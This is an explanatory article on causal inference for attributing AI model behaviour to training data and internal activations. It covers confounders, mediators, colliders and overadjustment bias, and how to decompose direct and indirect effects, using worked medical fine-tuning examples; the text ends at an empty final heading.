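# Controlling for mediators when attributing AI behaviour to training data and input features

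## What are causes, confounders and mediators when the thing explained is an AI model?

In AI research, attribution means tracing a model's behaviour back to its causes, such as certain documents in the training data or certain words in the question it was given. Researchers can seldom change one thing without changing others, so they often control for, or adjust for, other variables by comparing only cases where those variables have the same value. Adjusting for a variable helps when it affects both the supposed cause and the behaviour. When the cause acts on the behaviour through that variable, adjusting removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. The calculation is the same in both situations, and researchers cannot tell from the data alone which one they are in, so they have to know or assume which variables affect which.

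Suppose a developer adds medical text to a language model's training data, and both the model's internal medical knowledge and its answers to people who describe their symptoms change. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), for example, describes a training phase on medical textbooks, drug databases, treatment guidelines and anonymised patient records. The causal questions are whether the medical text (X) changed the answers (Y), and whether it did so by changing the knowledge (M). One could measure Y as the share of urgent cases in which the model tells the user to get help at once.

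### The parts of a model

To specify M, we need to know what a model consists of. A language model is a neural network that calculates a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them, and after training they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each input. The network is a stack of layers, each of which works on the activations of the layer before. In the transformer, the usual design for language models, a layer has two main parts. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

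Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict tokens across a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialised set. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, best known as LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W.

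Single activations rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. An *input* feature, by contrast, is a piece of the input, such as a word in a prompt or a column in a table. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, classes sparse autoencoders as correlational. A feature describes a pattern in the activations, and showing that the output depends on it requires an experiment.

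### Observing a value and setting it

X is the cause, or treatment, and Y is the outcome. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly changes. The simplest graph for the medical case is X → M → Y. A second arrow from X straight to Y would represent any influence that bypasses knowledge, for instance if the medical text also made the model's tone more cautious.

The notation Y(x) stands for the outcome that would occur if X were set to x. Here, Y(1) is how the model would answer after training that included the medical text, and Y(0) is how it would answer after the same training without it. Each training run yields only one of the two. The average effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for an average. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) apply this notation to the whole training recipe, including architecture, data and random seeds, in *Validity Threats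 for Foundation Model Research*. They point out that nobody can afford the ideal experiment for the largest models, which is to train many copies both ways.

E[Y(1)], the average outcome if every model were given medical text, differs from E[Y | X = 1], the average among models that happen to have had it. An intervention sets X, which some authors write as do(X = x). This removes every arrow that points into X, so whatever normally decides which models get medical text no longer does. Observing X leaves those arrows in place.

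Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out such an intervention at a small scale in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*. They trained five versions each of two base models on the same number of tokens and varied only the mix of textbook-style material and clinical cases. One test asked where a hospital patient would go on discharge. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (weights) got 15% right before the training, 26% after textbook-style material alone and 52% after clinical cases alone. These last two versions both scored about 77% on a general medical exam. Because the researchers set the mix, they can attribute the gap on the discharge test to the type of text. But the clinical training cases and the discharge test draw on the same database of hospital records, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

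### Confounders

Suppose that instead of running the experiment, an analyst compares published models trained on a lot of medical text with those trained on little. Newer models may well have been trained on more of it, and they also answer better for other reasons. Release date (Z) then affects both X and Y (X ← Z → Y). This makes Z a confounder, a common cause that links X and Y even if X has no effect on Y.

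König and colleagues give a real example in which calendar time is a confounder. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. This could reflect better architectures, but also changes in training data, which developers increasingly tuned over the same years towards the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

A confounder can also hide an effect. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, invent a cohort of 1,240 people in which an exposure raises the risk of a bad outcome from 53.2% to 66.9%. A plain comparison shows almost no difference, with the outcome occurring in 58.7% of exposed people and 57.3% of unexposed people. The comparison misses the effect because a high-risk group of 1,000 people makes up 92% of the unexposed but only 61% of the exposed.

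| Group | People | Risk if unexposed | Risk if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 1,000 | 60% | 75% |
| Low-risk | 240 | 25% | 33.3% |
| Plain comparison | 1,240 | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Weighted by group size | 1,240 | 53.2% | 66.9% |

The last row comes from the adjustment formula, which takes the average outcome within each group and weights it by the size of the group:

E[Y(x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

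It gives the right answer here because, within each group, the exposed and the unexposed would have fared equally well under the same exposure.

### Mediators

A mediator is a variable that the cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome, like M in X → M → Y. In a real model, we can't safely assume that either effect exists.

The first arrow, from training text to knowledge, was nearly missing in *MedLLM* (2026), which studied a model with only 0.1 billion parameters. Training on medical text halved the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. But the model scored only 27.9% on an exam with four options per question, where guessing gets 25%. It had picked up medical language but almost no facts that it could retrieve. So although the text changed the model, it would be wrong to explain the model's answers as the result of knowledge gained from that text.

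The second arrow, from M to the outcome, can fail too. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed, and separately identified the components on which performance depended. The layers that changed most were largely not the ones containing those components. A researcher who finds the layer that changed most after medical training has therefore found only a candidate for M.

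### Colliders

In X → C ← Y, C is a collider because both arrows point to it. A collider creates an association between its causes only when it is held fixed. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of two diseases that are unrelated in the general population, either of which is enough to put someone in hospital. Among hospital patients, people with one disease are less likely to have the other.

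If a leaderboard lists only models that were trained on medical text *or* score well on medical questions, every listed model trained without medical text is a high scorer. Within the list, medical text can then look useless or even harmful, even though it helps. Publication has a similar effect in practice. Some companies test many variants in private and publish only the best score, so, as König and colleagues explain, those companies' training choices look better than they are. An analyst who works only from published models has already held publication fixed, and so can introduce this bias without running a regression.

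### The back-door rule

The back-door rule, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1993, uses a causal graph to choose what to adjust for. A path is any chain of arrows that links X and Y, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path begins with an arrow *into* X, as in X ← Z → Y, and can carry association without causation. Adjusting for a variable on a path blocks the path, unless that variable is a collider. A collider blocks its path until someone adjusts for it or for something it causes. *Confounder Selection* (2022) states the rule as picking variables from before the treatment, X, that together block every back-door path. In the medical case, release date qualifies but M does not, because M comes after X.

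Even a variable measured before the treatment can be a bad control. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) includes the graph X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y. Suppose a company's interest in healthcare (U₁) leads it both to add medical text to its training data (X) and to publish medical papers (Z), while its research skill (U₂) leads to more papers and better models (Y). The number of papers is a collider, so adjusting for it opens a previously closed path between X and Y, even though it predates the training and correlates with both.

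Some variables that come after the treatment are safe to control for. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) gives the example of a variable that the treatment affects and that affects nothing further. The disk space that the training data take up would be one. Adjusting for such a variable reduces precision somewhat but adds no bias. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) still advises against controlling for post-treatment variables as a general rule. That seems the sensible default for AI models, since one can rarely be sure that a consequence of training does not affect the answers.

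All of this depends on having the right graph. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied, among other things, whether models name as a person's birthplace the place that appears most often near that person's name in the training text. They drew their graph by hand, over several rounds of discussion, and used it to decide which variables to adjust for. Wherever they left out an arrow, they assumed there was no direct influence.

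### Within one run and across training

The same questions arise at two points in a model's development and use. Within a single run, the weights are fixed, the cause is something in the input, and the candidate mediators are activations. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's whole computation as one causal graph, with every component between input and output as a possible mediator. Researchers know the full graph and can set any value in it, which is possible in few other sciences.

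Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, did this with drug classes. They asked Llama-based models which of two compounds is a vasoconstrictor, then changed the class to bronchoconstrictor, which flips the correct answer. They then reran the second prompt with some activations copied from the first to see whether this restored the original answer. This technique is called activation patching. Copying activations at the words that name the drug class had an effect in the first ten layers. The strongest effect for blocks of MLP layers averaged 0.76, where 1 is a complete return to the first prompt's preference.

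They also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to identify the drug class from the activations. When the activations of all the class name's tokens were added together, the probes were nearly perfect at every layer. Patching, which changes activations rather than reading them, made a difference at those tokens only in the early layers, even though the probes could still identify the drug class in later ones.

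Across training, the cause is the data, which change the weights, which then shape the activations on every later input. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) studied a case similar to the medical one, except that their medical text was wrong. They used low-rank fine-tuning to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts that described urgent situations, the original model recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time. The fine-tuned model's rate was more than 10 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 29.0). A control model fine-tuned the same way on *correct* advice showed no significant change, so the fall came from the content of the advice and not from fine-tuning itself.

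They then looked for M. The model's internal state had changed most at the third-to-last layer, and restoring the original model's activations there raised the urgent-care rate by 11.8 points. Doing the same at an early layer did not raise it significantly. This is decent evidence that part of the effect passes through the late layer, but the interval (2.2 to 20.4 points) is too wide to show how large that part is. A late layer's output also depends on all the layers before it, so the change may have begun in an earlier layer.

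### A mediator for which cause?

Whether a variable is a mediator depends on which cause and effect are being studied. The weights mediate the effect of training data on a model's answers, but not the effect of a prompt, because a prompt does not change them.

The same variable can be a mediator for one question and a confounder for another. Shinozaki and Suzuki give the example of patients with AIDS who start antiretroviral therapy, which their doctors may interrupt after seeing symptoms of pneumonia. The first round of therapy affects those symptoms, so they are a mediator of its effect. But the symptoms also influence whether therapy continues and predict death, so they are a confounder for the later treatment.

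Suppose a developer trains a model on medical text, tests its knowledge, and adds a second round of training only if the result is poor. Knowledge is a mediator for the first round (first round → knowledge → answers) and a confounder for the second (second round ← knowledge → answers). Models that get the second round had less knowledge after the first, so a plain comparison makes the second round look worse than it is. An analyst estimating the second round's effect should therefore adjust for the test result, but one estimating the whole effect of the first round should not.

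Telling a confounder from a mediator requires knowing what came first, and epidemiologists often don't know. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes research on physical activity in which obesity, measured once at the start, could be a cause of inactivity or a result of it. It notes that authors sometimes report results with and without adjusting for obesity. A developer with complete training logs can look up the order of events, but outsiders who study released models often cannot, because companies keep many training details private.

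## What goes wrong when a mediator is adjusted for as if it were a confounder?

An analyst who mistakes a mediator for a confounder may conclude that training data harmed a behaviour when the data actually improved it. This can happen with only four variables. For each of many training runs, let X be the share of medical text in the training data, M the model's medical knowledge midway through training, and Y the quality of its answers after training. U is another training choice, such as how carefully engineers filtered the rest of the data. U affects both M and Y, but nobody recorded it, and the developer chose X independently of it.

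### A linear example

Suppose the variables are related like this:

M = 0.8X + U + noise

Y = 0.1X + 0.5M + 0.6U + noise

X, U and the noise in M each have a variance of 1, and these three and the noise in Y are mutually independent. Raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.1 directly. It also raises M by 0.8, which raises Y by another 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the total effect is 0.5. Because X and U are independent, there is no back-door path, so a regression of Y on X alone gives the correct total effect.

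Now suppose the analyst notices that M correlates with both X and Y, takes it for a confounder and adds it to the regression. Rearranging the first equation gives M − 0.8X = U + noise, so anyone who knows M and X also knows the sum of U and the noise. These two have the same variance, so the best guess is that U makes up half of the sum:

U ≈ 0.5(M − 0.8X) = 0.5M − 0.4X

U is missing from the regression, so the coefficients on M and X absorb this guess:

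Y ≈ 0.1X + 0.5M + 0.6(0.5M − 0.4X) = −0.14X + 0.8M

The coefficient on X is now −0.14, as if medical text made the answers worse.

| Variables in the regression | Coefficient on X | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | Total effect |
| X and U | 0.5 | Total effect |
| X, M and U | 0.1 | Direct effect |
| X and M | −0.14 | Neither |

Two errors lower the estimate from 0.5 to −0.14. Holding M fixed removes the path X → M → Y, which takes away 0.4. It also makes X and U associated, because both affect M, which makes M a collider on the path X → M ← U → Y. This association takes away the remaining 0.24.

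Suppose two runs have the same knowledge score, but one had an extra unit of medical text. The text should have put that run 0.8 ahead, so something else must have lowered its score by 0.8. On average, half of this comes from a lower value of U, and a U that is 0.4 lower reduces Y by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Among runs with equal knowledge, then, those with more medical text tend to have had worse filtering, so adjusting for knowledge attributes the effect of the worse filtering to the text. If the analyst had recorded U and adjusted for it too, this second fault would disappear. The result would be 0.1, which is the direct effect but only a fifth of the total.

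Cinelli and colleagues derive a formula for the false path when every variable has a variance of 1 and X has no direct effect on Y. If a is the effect of X on M, b the effect of U on M, and c the effect of U on Y, the coefficient on X after adjusting for M is −abc / (1 − a²) instead of zero. The formula does not include the effect of M on Y, so this bias arises even if M has no influence on Y.

Epidemiologists use the term overadjustment bias for adjusting away part of a total effect. *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) defines it as controlling for a variable on a causal path from exposure to outcome, or for a consequence of that variable that serves as a proxy for it. The paper distinguishes this from unnecessary adjustment, which changes only the precision of an estimate. Collecting more data makes up for lost precision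 but does not reduce overadjustment bias. With a million training runs, the analyst above would still get −0.14, with a very narrow confidence interval.

Cinelli and colleagues, who call the same thing overcontrol bias, say a good set of controls must block every non-causal path between treatment and outcome, leave every causal path open, and open no new non-causal path. Adjusting for M breaks the second and third conditions.

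### The same faults in a randomised experiment

Random assignment doesn't prevent the bias from adjusting for a mediator, because that bias is introduced later, in the analysis. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, showed about 1,200 people a short biography of a judge on Colorado's supreme court. A random half read a version with an added statement that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. The participants, mostly Democrats, then rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. The endorsement lowered the average rating by 0.214 points.

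The researchers then controlled for how far each participant thought their own politics were from the judge's. The effect shrank to 0.057 points and was no longer statistically significant. The endorsement seemed to raise the judge's rating by 0.257 among participants who placed themselves close to her and to lower it by 0.460 among the rest.

The endorsement had changed who felt close to the judge. On average, people now saw her as more conservative, at 4.8 instead of 3.8 on a scale from 1 (liberal) to 7 (conservative). As a result, the people who felt close to her after reading about Trump were more conservative themselves (4.6) than those who felt close to her without reading about him (3.7). The "close" comparison therefore mixes the effect of the endorsement with a difference in politics between the two groups.

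Splitting the sample by a mediator and adding the mediator to a regression are closely related mistakes. Montgomery and colleagues show that when a mediator has two values, the bias from controlling for it is a weighted average of the biases in the two subgroups. So an analyst who drops every training run that scored poorly at the checkpoint has the same problem as one who puts the score in a regression.

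The mistake is common even among experimental researchers. Of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 controlled for or selected on a variable that the treatment could have affected. In nine of those, the article itself had shown that the treatment affected the variable.

### When leaving the variable out is also wrong

The example assumed that X and U were independent. If they aren't, omitting M also gives the wrong answer. Suppose companies that filter their data carefully also tend to include more medical text, so that X and U have a correlation of 0.5. The equations for M and Y stay the same, so the total effect is still 0.5. A regression on X alone now gives 1.05, and adding M gives 0.07. Adjusting happens to bring the estimate a little closer to the total effect here, but both estimates are off by more than 0.4.

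Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment*, wrote that in observational studies, adjusting for a post-treatment variable and leaving it out "can each lead to biased estimates, but for quite different reasons". Rosenbaum also named two circumstances in which adjusting for such a variable may be advisable.

Rosenbaum describes two cases in which adjusting for a variable that the treatment may have affected can still be useful. In the first, the variable is a plausible stand-in for something important but unmeasured from before the treatment. His example is using test scores from the second year of high school in place of scores from before high school. For a language model, an early checkpoint score could similarly stand in for the quality of the original model. In the second, treated and untreated groups differ greatly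 on a variable that the treatment was not expected to change much, which suggests that the groups already differed before treatment. In both cases, Rosenbaum recommends checking how the conclusion changes under a range of plausible assumptions about how much the treatment affects the variable.

### Proxies for a mediator

Analysts can't observe knowledge directly, so they have to use something it causes, such as an exam score. Adjusting for a consequence of a mediator removes part of the mediated effect. How much it removes depends on how closely the consequence tracks the mediator.

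To see this on its own, drop U from the example, so that M = 0.8X + noise and Y = 0.1X + 0.5M + noise. Let the exam score be P = bM + noise, with both M's noise and P's noise having a variance of 1. Applying the formula that Schisterman and colleagues derive for such proxies, the coefficient on X after adjusting for P is

0.1 + 0.4 / (1 + b²)

If the exam is unrelated to knowledge (b = 0), the coefficient is 0.5, the total effect. It falls to 0.3 when b = 1 and 0.18 when b = 2, and it approaches the direct effect of 0.1 as the exam becomes a near-perfect measure of knowledge. The values in between equal neither effect. A model's leaderboard rank, price and number of users may all depend partly on what it has learned, so adjusting for any of them can cause the same problem.

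Adjusting for a *cause* of the mediator is harmless if that cause is unrelated to X. Suppose the developer picks the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, without regard to the amount of medical text. Adjusting for the learning rate leaves the total effect intact, and Cinelli and colleagues note that doing so may even make the estimate more precise.

Schisterman and colleagues illustrate proxy adjustment with records of about 10 million births in the United States. Babies of mothers who reported smoking before pregnancy were 2.49 times as likely to die within 28 days as other babies. Adjusting for birth weight reduced the ratio to 2.03. If smoking harms the baby's development, and poor development leads both to low weight and to death, then birth weight is a proxy for a mediator and adjusting for it hides part of the harm. Overadjustment would therefore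 produce the same kind of drop that some analysts treat as a sign that they have removed confounding.

Adjusting for birth weight can also create a false association between smoking and infant death. Cinelli and colleagues discuss the older puzzle that, among babies of low birth weight, those born to smokers had a lower risk of death than those born to non-smokers. A plausible explanation is that a non-smoker's low-weight baby must be small for some other reason, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, which can be more dangerous than smoking. Smoking corresponds to medical text in the linear example, and the birth defect to poor filtering.

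### Why correlations cannot settle the matter

*Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) explains that mediators and confounders are statistically identical, so the data cannot show whether M is a mediator or a confounder.

The linear example can be turned round to show this. Suppose the developer measured knowledge *before* choosing the amount of medical text, and gave more text to the models that already knew more:

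X = 0.30M + noise

Y = −0.14X + 0.8M + noise

With the right amounts of noise, X, M and Y have exactly the same correlations as before. But M is now a confounder, so adjusting for it is correct, and the true effect of medical text is −0.14. The same data are therefore consistent with medical text either helping or doing harm.

Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, count six causal graphs that fit the data equally well when every pair among three variables is linked and there are no hidden common causes. The number rises to 25 if a hidden common cause can replace an arrow, and to 109 if a pair can have both. Most of those 109 graphs have effects that nobody can estimate without further assumptions.

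If the mediated effect gets weaker when an arrow is reversed, that is not evidence for the original graph, although some reviewers ask researchers to run this test. Cintron and Thoemmes show this with an example in which the true graph has a mediated effect of only 0.04. Reversing the arrow between M and Y gives a false graph with a mediated effect of 0.65, and the two graphs fit the data equally well.

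Randomising X reduces the 109 graphs to five. In all five, X affects both M and Y, so the total effect of X is not in doubt. It remains uncertain why M and Y are related. M may affect Y, Y may affect M, or a hidden cause may affect both, with or without one of those effects. The linear example, with an arrow from M to Y and an unrecorded U, is one of the five.

These counts apply to methods that use only correlations, as most regression analyses do. If the relationships are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, other methods can sometimes recover the direction of a causal arrow. Those methods require an assumption about the shape of the noise instead of one about timing, and the timing assumption is usually easier to defend for someone who could look at a training log.

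### Variables with both roles

Numbers show why ordinary regression fails for the developer who tests a model's knowledge after one round of medical training before deciding on a second, so that knowledge is both a mediator and a confounder. Let X₁ and X₂ be the amounts in the two rounds. Knowledge after the first round is M = 0.8X₁ + U + noise, as before. Weaker models get more text in the second round, and both rounds improve the answers:

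X₂ = −0.5M + noise

Y = 0.1X₁ + 0.5M + 0.3X₂ + 0.6U + noise

The relevant noise terms all have variance 1. If the developer fixed the second round in advance, an extra unit of text in the first round would raise Y by 0.5, and an extra unit in the second would raise it by 0.3. Ordinary regression cannot produce both numbers at once.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.5 | 0.3 |
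| Regression without M | 0.29 | −0.23 |
| Regression with M | −0.14 | 0.3 |

Leaving M out makes the estimates of both effects wrong. Adjusting for M corrects the estimate for the second round, but it blocks the main path through which the first round acts and opens the false path through U.

Estimating the two effects in sequence solves the problem. The analyst first estimates the second round's effect with M in the regression, which gives 0.3, and then subtracts 0.3X₂ from each model's Y to get the score the model would have had without the second round. Regressing that score on X₁ alone gives 0.5. The procedure works here because the effects add up and the developer's decision depended on the recorded score, not on U.

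Another solution is inverse probability weighting, which the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) introduces in its chapter on randomised experiments. Each run is weighted by the inverse of its probability, given its history, of getting the second round it got. In the weighted data, M no longer predicts the second round, so the analyst does not need to adjust for M. The same structure appears whenever a model's progress influences which data it sees next.

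Influence can also run in both directions. In *Why "controlling for a variable" doesn't (usually) work*, Dynomight (2022) considers drinking and eating, which may encourage each other and may both affect weight. The association between alcohol and weight is stronger than the real effect if we don't control for food, and weaker if we do. Estimating the real effect requires knowing how much of the link between alcohol and food runs each way.

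### Finding mediation where there is none

Researchers often add M to a regression on purpose, to find out how an effect works. If the coefficient on X shrinks, they conclude that X acts through M. But the false path through U shrinks the coefficient too. Keep the equation for M from the linear example and change the one for Y so that M has no effect on it:

Y = 0.24X + 0.6U + noise

Regressing on X alone gives the correct effect, 0.24. Adding M reduces the coefficient on X to 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, which would usually be interpreted as M mediating 100% of the effect, even though it mediates none of it.

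Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, got the same result in a simulation, where the analysis estimated that 100% of the effect passed through a variable that did nothing. In the paper's example, a course randomly assigns weekly quizzes to some students, and those students do better in the final exam. The researcher suspects that quizzes make students study longer, and controls for study time. But students who love maths study longer and also do better for other reasons. A student without quizzes who studied as long as one with them probably loves maths more, so at equal study time the quizzes look less useful than they are.

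Simonsohn thinks this probably affects the vast majority of published mediation analyses, since a researcher who proposes a mediator usually has reason to expect it to correlate with the outcome anyway. Montgomery and colleagues describe an example from a laboratory study of elections. Electoral competition led candidates to promise more, and the estimated effect of competition on their generosity in office shrank after controlling for promises. The researchers took this as evidence that promises were the mechanism. They may have been, but naturally generous candidates could also promise more and give more, which alone could have shrunk the estimate.

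The error can also go the other way. If U raised knowledge but *lowered* the quality of the answers, the false path would increase the coefficient on X, and the regression would understate mediation.

### Deciding what to adjust for

For the total effect of X, the question to ask about each candidate variable is whether it would have been different if the developer had chosen a different X. This is a question about causes, and timing only helps to answer it. A variable that was fixed before X cannot depend on X, but a later one may or may not. (For a controlled direct effect, with M set to a chosen value, the analyst does have to adjust for M, and for the common causes of M and Y as well.)

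1. **If the variable would have been the same**, adjust for it where it blocks a back-door path, unless it is a collider that would open another.
2. **If it would have changed**, leave it out when it affects Y, is a consequence of Y, or is a consequence of something on the path from X to Y.
3. **If it would have changed and also influenced a later treatment**, estimate the effects in sequence or use weighting.
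4. **If it would have changed but is the only stand-in for an unrecorded common cause**, report the estimate with and without it, and test how much the answer depends on the assumed effect of X on the variable.
5. **If nobody knows**, look for the order of events in the training records. Failing that, report both estimates along with the causal graph that each one requires. The true effect need not lie between them.

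## Which causal effect does an attribution question ask for?

Adjusting for a mediator is a mistake if the aim is to estimate the total effect. But some attribution questions are about a single path from cause to outcome. To answer one, the analyst can change the cause while holding the mediator either at a chosen value or at the value it would have had without that change, or can change the mediator while holding the cause fixed. If the cause and the mediator interact, one of these choices can give 0% of the total effect and another 100%.

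In the medical case, X is now 1 if the training data include the medical text and 0 if not. M(x) is the knowledge the model would have if a researcher set X to x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome that would follow if the researcher set X to x and M to m.

### Total and controlled direct effects

The total effect lets everything downstream of X respond:

TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

A developer deciding whether to remove the medical text needs the total effect, because removing the text also removes the knowledge the model gained from it. The decision doesn't depend on whether the damage comes through that lost knowledge or by another route.

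The controlled direct effect sets the mediator to the same value m for every model:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

A hospital that plans to connect whichever model it buys to a medical reference database might ask whether the training text still matters once the model has the facts either way. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The total effect is what one needs to judge the drug under patients' present habits, but deciding whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin requires the drug's effect at particular doses of aspirin.

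There is no controlled *indirect* effect. We can block the route through M by holding M fixed, but the direct arrow from X to Y has no variable on it that we could hold fixed to block the direct route. Subtracting CDE(m) from the total effect doesn't give an indirect effect either, because the difference can be non-zero even when X has no influence on M. Didelez (2026), in *Why we Should Rethink Causal Mediation, and What to Do Instead*, thinks controlled direct effects are enough for many applications, and doubts that splitting a total effect into direct and indirect parts is a useful research question.

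### Natural direct and indirect effects

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate an exposure's direct effect from the effect it has through an intermediate variable. They defined a "pure" direct effect, which Pearl later renamed the natural direct effect. Here the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the treatment, which can differ from case to case:

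NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

The natural direct effect suits an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden causal path. Pearl takes the standard from a 1996 US court ruling on job discrimination, in which the question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if only the employee's race, age or sex had been different. For a model that ranks job applicants, X would be gender and M qualifications, and the auditor would change each applicant's gender while leaving their qualifications as they are. To measure a controlled direct effect, the auditor would give every applicant the same qualifications, such as a master's degree, and so could miss discrimination that only affects applicants without one.

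For the natural indirect effect, X stays put and only the mediator moves. It has two versions, depending on where X stays:

From the untreated state: E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)]

From the treated state: E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the untreated version of the indirect effect "pure" and the treated version "total". The untreated version measures whether the extra knowledge would improve the answers of a model that had gained nothing else from the text. The treated version measures how much of the improvement would disappear if the trained model lost only that knowledge. Someone looking for a mechanism usually wants both, since a mediator can be necessary for an effect without being enough to produce it.

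The natural direct effect and the *treated* version of the indirect effect add up to the total effect, because E[Y(1, M(0))] cancels. In a linear model without interaction, both versions of the indirect effect are equal. In the four-variable example, the total effect is 0.5, the direct effect is 0.1, and the indirect effect is 0.4 in both versions.

### When the cause and the mediator interact

Suppose the medical text always produces the knowledge, so M = X, and also gives the model a habit of telling people what to do next. The model sends a user to hospital only if it has both the knowledge and the habit, so Y = 1 only if X and M are both 1. Pearl describes a case with the same structure, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The last column shows the opposite case, in which either X or M is enough for Y = 1.

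| Effect | Calculation | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Controlled direct, M set to 0 | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Controlled direct, M set to 1 | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Natural direct | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Natural indirect, untreated state | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Natural indirect, treated state | Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

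When a behaviour needs both the knowledge and training's other effects, removing the knowledge from the trained model removes the whole effect, but giving it to an untrained model does nothing. One researcher could therefore report that knowledge mediates all of the effect and another that it mediates none, without either making an error. When either is enough to produce the behaviour, the natural direct effect and the untreated indirect effect each equal the total effect, so they add up to 200% of it.

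The gap between the two indirect effects is the mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it as

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0))

It equals 1 when both are needed and −1 when either is enough.

A less extreme case shows what this means for a claim such as "60% of the effect is mediated". Let M now be whether the model recognises that the symptoms in a given prompt are dangerous. Suppose the text raises the share of prompts where it does so from 20% to 80%, and the model recommends urgent care at these rates, whichever prompts it recognises:

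| | Danger not recognised | Danger recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Without medical text | 10% | 20% |
| With medical text | 22% | 72% |

The overall rate of recommending urgent care rises from 12% to 62%, a total effect of 50 points. A model trained on the text but with the old level of recognition would recommend it 32% of the time. The natural direct effect is therefore 20 points, and the indirect effect from the treated state is 30 points, or 60% of the total. But a model not trained on the text but with the new level of recognition would recommend it 18% of the time, so the indirect effect from the untreated state is 6 points, or 12% of the total.

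*Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016) gives general formulas for regressions with an interaction term. If the average of Y is θ₀ + θ₁X + θ₂M + θ₃XM and the average of M is β₀ + β₁X, then the natural direct effect is θ₁ + θ₃β₀. The indirect effect is β₁(θ₂ + θ₃) from the treated state and β₁θ₂ from the untreated state. In the table above, θ₃ is 40 points and β₁ is 0.6, so the two indirect effects differ by β₁θ₃, or 24 points.

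So such a percentage means little unless the researcher says which state it starts from. The 12% is relevant to a developer who hopes to get most of the benefit by supplying the knowledge some other way, and the 60% to one who worries that the trained model might later forget what it learned. The percentage also depends on the model the developer started with. If recognition had started at 50% instead of 20%, with the same four rates, the 60% would have been 32% (15 points out of 47). When the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, the percentage can be negative or exceed 100%.

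### Several mediators

Mediators can affect one another. Suppose the medical text also improves the model's grasp of medical vocabulary (L), which helps it recognise danger (M) and also affects the answer in other ways. A path-specific effect measures only what travels along chosen arrows. For the route X → M → Y alone, it is

E[Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0)))] − E[Y(0)]

Only M responds directly to the new value of X, while everything else behaves as if the text had been left out. An auditor needs this kind of effect when the rules allow some indirect routes and forbid others. For example, an employer might be allowed to let gender affect a ranking through years of experience but not through the name of a women's sports club on a CV.

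Some of these effects cannot be estimated from ordinary data even when every variable is recorded. With L in the graph, the natural direct effect around M depends on Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0))). This requires vocabulary (L) to take its treated value where it affects the answer directly and its untreated value where it affects M. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) recounts a proof by Avin and colleagues that data on X, L, M and Y do not determine this quantity without further assumptions.

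### Estimating the effects from observation

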